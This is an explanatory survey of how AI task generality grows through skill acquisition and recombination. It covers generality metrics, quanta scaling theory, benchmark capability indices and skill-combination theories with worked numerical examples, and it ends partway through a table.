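# Capability Recombination and the Growth of Task Generality in AI Systems

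## Skills, tasks and what it means for an AI system to become more general

For most of the field's history, an AI system did one job, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. A modern language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can draft a contract, translate it, and write the code for a website that displays it. Task generality is the range of tasks a system can do at a stated level of reliability. It can grow when a system learns to do something new or when it combines things it could already do.

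Suppose a manager asks for a two-page market report on heat pump sales in Poland. The writer has to find the sales figures, calculate how fast sales grew, and explain the result in readable prose. Search, arithmetic and prose writing are component skills (also called capabilities), which a tester can examine separately and which many larger tasks draw on. The market report is a composite task because it needs several component skills, together or in sequence. The number of component skills a task needs is its combination size, k, which is three in this case.

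Acquisition occurs when a system gains a component skill that it did not have in usable form. For example, further training might teach arithmetic to a model that searches and writes well but cannot calculate a growth rate. A model that already has all three skills may combine them to write its first market report, which is an example of recombination.

To recombine the three skills, the system also has to search before it calculates, pick the right figures out of the results and pass them on in the right form. Choosing skills, ordering them and passing results between them is called coordination. If the search returns one year's sales in thousands and the next year's in single units, and nobody converts them, the report will be wrong even if the system performs each skill correctly. The model can coordinate by itself, or it can rely on a harness, the software around a model that splits up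 work, calls tools and passes results along. Some tests measure coordination fairly directly. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one called MultiCAT-Bench, in which a response counts as correct only if the model used no tools when the task needed none, or chose every tool and parameter correctly when it did need them.

Whether a new ability counts as acquisition or recombination depends on how finely the tester divides skills. For example, calculating a growth rate requires subtraction, division and knowing which year is the base. A model's first growth rate counts as recombination if the tester lists those three skills separately, but as acquisition if the tester lists "growth rates" as one skill. Skills have no natural unit, so any claim about the relative shares of acquisition and recombination has to include the list of skills it is based on.

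Both can happen at any stage of a model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which produces a base model with much of its knowledge already in place. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Effective compute measures the total computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. An algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result doubles the effective compute.

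### What one more skill is worth

Ten component skills can form 45 pairs and 120 triples. There are 1,023 (2^10 − 1) possible sets in total, ranging from single skills to all ten together. An eleventh skill adds 10 pairs, 45 triples and 1,024 sets in total, including the new skill alone. Each additional skill therefore roughly doubles the number of possible combinations.

This is why recombination figures in forecasts of very fast growth, and also why those forecasts need care. A possible combination is not necessarily a task that the system does or that anyone wants. Search, arithmetic and prose can be combined to make a market report, but keeping a musical beat, geometry and English spelling have no obvious combined use. Treating all 1,023 sets as usable also assumes unlimited coordination, meaning that any set of component skills, however large, can work together without loss or overhead.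 If a system can join at most three skills at a time, ten skills give 175 sets and the eleventh adds 56, an increase of about a third, whereas the unlimited count doubled.

Imperfect reliability reduces the number further. If a task needs k skills, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p^k. This is the AND rule, since every skill must work for the task to succeed. With p = 0.9, a task that needs five skills succeeds 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59) and one that needs ten succeeds 35% of the time. Independence is an idealisation, since in real models one skill can interfere with another.

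The table applies the rule to the counting example. It shows how many sets of skills a system can use at two levels of reliability, assuming perfect coordination.

| System | Possible sets | Sets that succeed at least 50% of the time | Sets that succeed at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 skills, each 90% reliable | 1,023 | 847 | 55 |
| 11 skills, each 90% reliable | 2,047 | 1,485 | 66 |
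| 10 skills, each 95% reliable | 1,023 | 1,023 | 385 |

Adding a new skill helps more than making the old skills slightly more reliable if the user accepts a 50% success rate. If the user needs 80%, however, the new skill adds only 11 sets of skills, while the improvement in reliability adds 330. The range of tasks can therefore grow a great deal without new skills or better coordination, and a study that credits all such growth to recombination will overstate recombination's contribution.

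### How researchers measure generality

The simplest measure of generality counts the tasks on which a system passes a threshold. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in their Levels of AGI framework. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as versatile as a person.) They define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) starts from the same definition. The thresholds are based on human performance. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. The count depends heavily on the threshold, and in the table above the same system can do 847 tasks at one threshold and 55 at another.

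Counting tasks also requires a list of which tasks to count. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) instead defines generality as expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks, with no fixed set of core tests. The paper points out that the mean alone is not enough, because two systems can have the same mean when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. It therefore plots success against difficulty and treats a system as more general the more tightly its successes cluster at the easy end before a clean drop. The idea is sound, but the formula is flawed because its measure of spread also increases as a system solves harder tasks. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 is therefore rated less general than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 5.

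Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer graded levels of breadth. A system at G.0 has no ability in any domain. The higher levels require mastery of one task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) or all of them (G.5). AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2. These levels are easy to apply, but they are coarse and can miss an improvement in coordination. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer, are both at G.3. Claude scores higher on another of the paper's scales, goal complexity, because it can coordinate several objectives and carry out longer sequences of action.

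Generality can be tracked from model to model by averaging scores across domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) weights ten broad abilities equally, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on a century of test results. A score of 100% represents a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing anything new in long-term memory.

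The paper acknowledges that weighting the domains equally is a choice, but taking an average can mislead more seriously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining domains contain. The problem is worse for tasks that combine skills, because a system with nine skills out of ten has only 511 of the 1,023 possible non-empty combinations. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that complex tasks rarely use one domain alone, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

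### Why GPT-5 scored both 58% and 24%

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the domain scores and changed the arithmetic. His paper, which dates from October 2025, puts GPT-5's average at 58%, a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. His objection is that an average lets strength in one domain pay for weakness in another. He replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent r:

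M(r) = ((s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. M(r) is the ordinary average at r = 1, the geometric mean in the limit at r = 0, and the harmonic mean at r = −1. The lower the exponent, the more a weak domain pulls down the result. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Fourati averages M(r) over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

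Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. That zero reduces the harmonic mean, and nearly every other mean below r = 0, to effectively zero, so almost half of the range adds nothing to the score. (Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. Without that substitution, the geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%.) He also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. He gives no overall score for it, but his formula yields about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%. Because the measure can more than double when one weak domain improves slightly, it is useful for detecting bottlenecks but tracks steady progress poorly.

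Fourati argues that the lower number is nearer the truth because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns. This is weak support, since nothing shows that the two percentages are on the same scale. A better argument is that some abilities are bottlenecks. How much a missing ability limits a system in practice depends on whether the system can work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, engineers make up for missing long-term memory by loading whole codebases into the model's working memory for each session. Recombining existing abilities can therefore substitute for one the system has not acquired, though Hendrycks and colleagues say this stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

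Newer scores exist but do not continue the series. Fourati applied his method to 17 public benchmarks and got 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model of November 2025. This is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two are not comparable. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 72% on those benchmarks and its lowest result was 23%, with no zero to pull the score down because none of them tested long-term memory storage. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes newer models in its composite Capabilities Index, where GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. However, the index measures overall performance, not breadth.

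*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that generality is the wrong target. It holds that people are specialists too, who don't notice the tasks they cannot do, and that with limited resources a specialised system will outperform a general one. It proposes measuring how fast a system learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, under real limits of time and memory, it can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Their distinction is useful whichever side is right, because the number of tasks a system can do now is a poor guide to how fast it will learn new ones.

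A rising score also doesn't show how a model improved. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a warning by François Chollet, who designed the first ARC puzzles, that enough training data can produce skill on a benchmark without any general ability to reason. A model that passes a test of composite tasks may have combined its skills in a new way, or it may have practised thousands of similar tasks in training. Tests of finished work have the same problem. One of them, GDPval-AA, which VentureBeat described when it was added to a widely used index, has models produce the kinds of documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations make, and ranks the models by blind comparison of the results. The heat pump report would suit this test, but the ranking would show only which model wrote the better report, not whether that model had learned to write market reports or had worked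 out how to make one from search, arithmetic and prose. How much of the growth in what AI systems can do comes from acquisition, and how much from recombination? How large can a combination get before it stops working?

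## How models acquire new skills, one at a time or many together

As developers add data and computing power, language models' overall error in predicting the next word falls along a regular curve, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, a small model may fail at adding four-digit numbers while a larger model of the same design does it reliably. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an account of how models acquire skills that explains both patterns.

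Its basic unit is the "quantum", an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as recalling one fact or carrying out one algorithm. Quanta are component skills cut very fine, so a skill like arithmetic would contain many of them. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, with nothing in between. They also assume that some quanta reduce the prediction error more than others, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. Their last assumption is that the quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law, meaning that a few come up constantly while a very long tail hardly ever does. If skill i is the i-th most common, the share of examples that use it is

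pᵢ = c · i^−(1+a)

The exponent a controls how fast the frequencies fall, and the constant c makes them add up to 1. With a = 0.5, the most common skill appears in 38% of examples, the tenth in 1.2% and the hundredth in 0.04%.

Suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. In a training set of D examples, skill i appears about D · pᵢ times, so the network learns every skill down to the one that appears just τ times. Setting D · pₙ = τ gives the number of skills learned:

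n = (cD/τ)^(1/(1+a))

When a = 0.5, ten times the data therefore gives 10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6 times as many skills. The table shows this calculation for τ = 100.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Share of examples that need a skill the network lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 52 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 244 | 4.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,135 | 2.3% |

The last column shows why the curve is smooth. In the basic version of the model, each example depends on a single skill, and learning that skill lowers the error by the same amount wherever it appears. The avoidable error is then proportional to the share of examples whose skill the network lacks, which is the sum of pᵢ over all skills beyond n, or roughly (c/a) · n^−a. Substituting the formula for n shows that the avoidable error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). When a = 0.5, this is D^(−1/3), so ten times the data removes 54% of the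 avoidable error.

The network still learns each skill suddenly. With 100,000 examples, the 53rd skill appears about 99 times, one short of the threshold. With slightly more data, it reaches the threshold, and the network goes from failing at that skill to succeeding. However, only about one example in a thousand uses the skill, so the total error barely changes. The error curve is smooth because it averages many such jumps.

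Under these assumptions, each new skill takes more data to learn than the last because it is rarer. When a = 0.5, doubling the number of skills takes 2.8 times the data. If every skill occupies the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a model twice as large has room for twice as many skills, though it still needs enough data to learn them.

### The sparse parity experiment

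Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to test whether a real network would behave as the arithmetic predicts. Each input is a string of ones and zeros in two parts. The first part contains a single one, whose position indicates which subtask to do. The second part contains 100 bits, and each subtask uses a fixed set of three of them. The network has to answer whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. For example, if a subtask uses bits 4, 31 and 88, and they hold 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". The network has to learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses.

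The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The researchers trained small networks, with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average error fell along a power law, as predicted. But each subtask went from unsolved to solved over a fairly narrow range of data or network size, and the networks generally learned the common subtasks first. The pattern was noisier for network size, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns. The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can produce a smooth curve, but it shows this only for data that the researchers had already divided into separate skills.

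Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with equations simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which play the part of two layers in a network. While both numbers are small, neither changes much. Growth in one then speeds up growth in the other, until the skill reaches full strength. This produces an S-shaped curve:

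strength of skill k at time T = 1 / (1 + A · e^(−B · pₖ · T))

A depends on the skill's initial strength, and B combines the learning rate with a constant that the researchers fit to a real network. Both are the same for every skill, so frequency alone determines when a skill emerges. With a = 0.6, the second skill is a third as common as the first and takes three times as long to emerge, and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

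Nam and colleagues fitted their constant to a network trained on a single skill. They then predicted when a network trained on five skills would acquire each one, and their predictions were close to the actual times. They did the same for data and network size, with a separate constant for each. A skill took about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that its skills also appeared at the intervals the power law implies.

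The equations were less accurate about what happened after a skill first appeared. Real networks took longer than predicted to perfect it. They also learned more abruptly as the amount of data increased, perhaps because they treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise.

The solvable model also predicts how the number of skills learned grows with computation, which is often the limiting resource. Nam and colleagues define computation as model size multiplied by training time. Learning n skills requires a size proportional to n and a time proportional to n^(1+a), so the computation required grows as n^(2+a). With a = 0.5, ten times the computation yields only 2.5 times as many skills. The earlier figure of 4.6 times as many skills from ten times the data assumes that the network has enough capacity and training time.

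Measurements of one skill can be used to predict the others because the task makes all of them equally hard and completely separate. No input requires two subtasks, and in the equations, practice at one doesn't affect another. Real skills are more interdependent. Long multiplication uses addition, so a model trained on many multiplication examples may still have to learn to add first. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network of dependencies might describe skills better than a list ordered by frequency. Sparse parity is therefore a clean test of how models acquire skills, but it can't test recombination because the task contains nothing to combine.

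### Do language models learn this way?

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of seven models of the same design, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Average error in the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. The error on some words dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a word that depends on a single quantum. For most words, the error fell at several sizes.

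Michaud and colleagues explain this by proposing that most predictions draw on several quanta, which appear at different model sizes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 words that it predicted correctly and grouped them by which parameters further training on each word would adjust. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, each word continued a sequence of numbers. If quanta follow a power law, the sizes of these groups should too, and the earlier measurement of 0.083 for a implies an exponent of 1.083. The measured exponent was about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The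 two figures are compatible, but the uncertainty is more than twice as large as 0.083. The difference would matter to a forecaster, because ten times the data gives 8.4 times the skills if a is 0.083, but 6.4 times if it is 0.24.

The lower value of a also shows how much progress measured in skills can differ from progress measured in error. Ten times the data would give 8.4 times as many skills but remove only 16% of the avoidable error, because most of the new skills would be too rare to affect the average.

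Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but revised how fast models learn them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which gives size and training time the same exponent and fits published results better. If that is right, the number of skills grows in direct proportion to training time. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

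*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quanta model to training that repeats the same text. Repetition does not add rare skills that the text lacks, so the number of skills depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique text, whereas the original quanta model treated size and data as separate limits. A developer who runs short of new text therefore gains less from making the model larger.

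### One number for every benchmark

If networks acquire skills separately, a model's results on one test might seem a poor guide to its results on another. In practice, they are a good guide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the predicted score is

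score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

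Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The formula makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. The formula's errors show some of what that number misses. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

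Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why a single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores so well. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

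The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Many models had not taken every test, so the analysis used estimates based on similar models for the missing scores. This may have made the results look more alike than they are.

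### A deep world or a contingent one

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo looked like an example of the contingent world, since its superhuman ability at Go gave it no other skills. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them overtake specialised programs at many language tasks.

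In a deep world, progress on a few skills would also advance many others at no extra cost, whereas in a contingent world a developer would have to pay for each skill, so task generality would grow only with continued spending.

The first component does not favor the deep world, because developers who train for every benchmark would produce the same result. Suppose that 30 benchmarks test 30 unrelated abilities. Half of the variation in each score comes from the total budget that the developer spreads over all 30, and the other half is specific to that ability. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component captures (1 + 29 × 0.5)/30, or 52%, of the variation. Epoch AI found about half. Epoch AI itself accepts that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

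The quanta model leads to the same conclusion. Its skills are independent, but a network with 244 of them has all the skills of a network with 52, plus others, so it will do at least as well on every test. The number of skills, n, would therefore predict all of the scores even though no skill had helped with any other. Skills can appear together because one large training run teaches many of them.

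The second component is more informative, because in a strictly deep world a company could not make its models especially good at particular things. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models are strongest at these but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The prediction errors that Ho and colleagues found also count against a strictly deep world, but they come from much the same scores, so they are not independent evidence. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training, such as practice environments for particular industries, because developers would have less reason to buy it if skills spread by themselves. This evidence is still indirect, because specialised training may also improve other skills, and the spending alone does not show whether it does.

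A better test would use a benchmark unlike anything in the training data and check whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. Epoch AI has proposed this test but has not run it. One obstacle is that outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model. Another is that researchers pay more attention to benchmarks on which leading models do badly, so the benchmarks that stay in use are a biased sample.

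*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a self-described exploratory forum post, draws a related contrast between a single method that works across all domains and an ensemble of narrow methods. It predicts slower progress from an ensemble because an improvement in one domain need not carry over to others. An ensemble could still improve in every domain by getting better at choosing and coordinating its parts. The post gives human face recognition as a possible example of specialisation. Some people lose it through brain damage but can still tell objects apart, while a very rare condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. But in people born blind, the brain area normally used for vision can take over tasks such as reading Braille, so some of the brain's specialisation depends on experience. Language models learn very differently from brains, and neither example settles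 how a model's skills depend on one another.

### Profiles with several dimensions

A tester can measure many abilities in each model, rather than giving it a single score, and see whether they rise together. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe that rates test questions on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale runs from 0, for no such demand, to a top category of 5 or above. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written rules.

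A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, and its higher ability on the third scale doesn't make up for the difference. A single average would not show why the model failed.

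The ratings also show another reason benchmark scores correlate, which is that many tests require abilities they do not claim to measure. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also places considerable demands on most of the other scales. Scores on two benchmarks that share a hidden requirement will rise together when models get better at it, even if the benchmarks are named for unrelated skills. Because the tasks already combine several skills, their scores cannot cleanly show how each skill develops.

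Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that abilities improved in groups. Larger models had more knowledge, but models trained to reason step by step before answering improved most in other areas, including logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding what other people think, though this last result rests on only about 300 questions. Small reasoning models kept some of these gains despite having less knowledge than large models. This counts against a strictly deep world, because different kinds of investment raised different abilities, and also against a strictly contingent one, because one kind of training raised several abilities at once.

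The profiles helped predict success on new questions. For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The program reached 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It matched the program on familiar tasks but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

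These results show that the ratings capture something general, but they don't show that 18 separate abilities exist. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. They also compared their method with a model's average accuracy, which is the same for every question. A fairer test of the one-number theory would give each question a single difficulty rating, as the Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, and all 15 models date from early 2025 or before. The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) emphasises its finding that disputes over whether AI can reason often arise because tests demand different levels of reasoning.

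### From ability profiles to workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adapts ADeLe's method to newer models and connects their abilities to jobs. It covers 19,535 questions and six models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers began with 18 capabilities but dropped two that the automatic raters could not score consistently. Hard questions tended to demand many capabilities at once, which made the capabilities hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged the remaining 16 into eight.

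All six profiles were strong in knowledge, language and social understanding and weak in reasoning about actions and objects. Scores varied much more between capabilities than between models, but the size of the best models' lead depended on the capability. On the study's logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and simulating actions, while the next best model scored 2.37. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also led clearly in integrating information and controlling their own processing, but their lead in knowledge and language was comparatively small. The two areas where they led most are both closely related to coordination. The questions may understate these differences because they were mostly text and included little long planning or tool use.

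The researchers also asked workers to rate how important each capability was to their tasks, and kept 410 responses. Planning, knowledge, working memory and language were important in almost every kind of work. As a result, the ranking of the models hardly changed across the 18 activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all of them. A model can therefore look better in general because it is better at a few abilities that most tasks share. The rankings compare how well the models suit the work but do not predict how often they would complete it, because the workers did not say how much of each capability a task demanded.

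To calculate the profiles, Prunty and colleagues had to decide how strengths and weaknesses combine. For each capability, they subtracted the demand from the model's level to get a margin. If a model exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, the average margin is +1, which gives a 73% chance of success when the formula's baseline is zero. If only the weakest capability counts, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. They used a soft minimum, a rule between these two that gives more weight to the weakest capability, and it puts the chance at 42%.

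The study does not show that real tasks work this way. Prunty and colleagues chose the soft minimum because it worked best on simulated models whose abilities they already knew, and they used the same rule to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them. Their workplace rankings use a different rule, the geometric mean, which lets strengths partly make up for weaknesses. They leave to future work the question of how far a weak skill limits performance on a real task that needs several skills.

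## How separate skills become composite ones: theories and tests

A model that can search, calculate and write must still combine these skills to produce a market report. The basic quanta model does not cover this step, because each example in it needs only one skill. Three other theories cover it but differ on what a model needs to combine skills. In the first, it needs only a lower error rate. In the second, it needs to have learned the last of the separate skills. In the third, it needs training texts that link the skills, either directly or through a chain of other skills.

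### A graph of skills and texts

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the observation that ordinary text already mixes skills. Its example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know that demonstrations can turn violent.

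Their skill graph links a skill to a piece of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, if understanding the text requires that skill. They assume for simplicity that every text requires the same number of skills, d. A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts linked to that skill on which the model answers comprehension questions correctly. Competence on a pair of skills is measured the same way, using texts linked to both. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, so the measure tends to understate what the model can do.

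The theory rests on two main assumptions. The first is that each text combines d skills drawn at random, with common skills drawn more often. The second is that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error closely tracks its mistakes on comprehension questions. The rest of the error is unavoidable because a writer could have continued a sentence in several ways. Arora and Goyal also take from earlier measurements that the avoidable error roughly halves when model size and training data both grow tenfold.

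Suppose a model fails on 10% of texts. It does not follow that it fails on 10% of the texts for each skill, because the failures might all involve the same few skills. Random mixing limits how far this can go. Every text that needs a particular skill also needs d − 1 others drawn at random, so failures on those texts spread the damage. Let θ be the share of texts the model fails on. At least 1 − α of the skills have a failure rate of at most βθ whenever

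d · θ · KL(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ), which reflects how many ways the failures can be arranged among the texts. KL(q ‖ α) = q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α)), which reflects how unlikely it is that the worst skills, a share α of all skills, would receive a share q of the damage by chance. When the unlikelihood outweighs the number of arrangements, no arrangement can put that much of the damage on those skills. With θ = 0.1 and d = 8, at least 80% of the skills fail on at most 31% of their texts. With d = 16, the 31% drops to 25%. The theory therefore predicts that, at the same error rate, a model learns skills better from texts that need more of them.

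The step from single skills to combinations uses the same formula. Suppose a larger model fails on only 5% of texts. Now join the texts in random pairs. At most 10% of the joined texts contain a failure, and each one needs 16 skills, which make eight random pairs. The calculation for pairs of skills has the same inputs, 10% and eight, that the calculation for single skills had before. At least 80% of pairs therefore fail on at most 31% of the joined texts that use them. In general, dividing the loss by k gives combinations of k skills the same guarantee that single skills had before. (Loss here means the avoidable error.)

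Since the loss halves each time model size and data both increase tenfold, a model that is good at single skills becomes equally good at pairs after one such increase, at sets of four after two and at sets of eight after three. These are minimum rates. Computation is roughly proportional to model size times data, so at these rates each doubling of the combination size takes about a hundred times the computation.

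The result resembles the AND rule in reverse. If two skills each fail independently 10% of the time, the pair fails 19% of the time. Halving each skill's failure rate to 5% brings the pair's back to just under 10%. Arora and Goyal's guarantee, however, does not require failures to be independent. It also needs no separate allowance for coordination, because the texts require several skills together, so the loss already includes any trouble in combining them.

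If Arora and Goyal's assumptions hold, much of a model's ability to use several skills together must come from recombination. They imagine 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the model is good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 10³² ways to draw eight skills in order, far more than the training data could contain.

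The assumption that skills mix at random is the weakest part of the argument. A contract, for example, combines legal skills with each other but rarely with knowledge of musical harmony. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or coding, but their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in each cluster. It also gives no guarantees about combinations that no cluster produces, or about combinations larger than d.

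### Waiting for the slowest skill

Arora and Goyal expect combination size to grow gradually, but experiments with image generators suggest that a particular composite ability can still appear suddenly. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Training covered only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training pictures in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

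The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but it made most of them red, the most common colour. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue correctly in combinations that differed from the training pictures in one property. It suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle only around the 40th pass. Progress looked smooth when the researchers averaged the scores for shape, colour and size, but when they multiplied the scores, so that a picture counted as correct only if all three were right, poor performance on colour kept the result low until it jumped.

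Okawa and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If a model has a chance p of learning each skill at each training step, and a composite task needs k skills, the chance that it can do the task after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^k

The table shows the result for p = 0.1.

| Training steps | One skill | Five skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% | 1% |
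| 20 | 88% | 52% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% | 65% |

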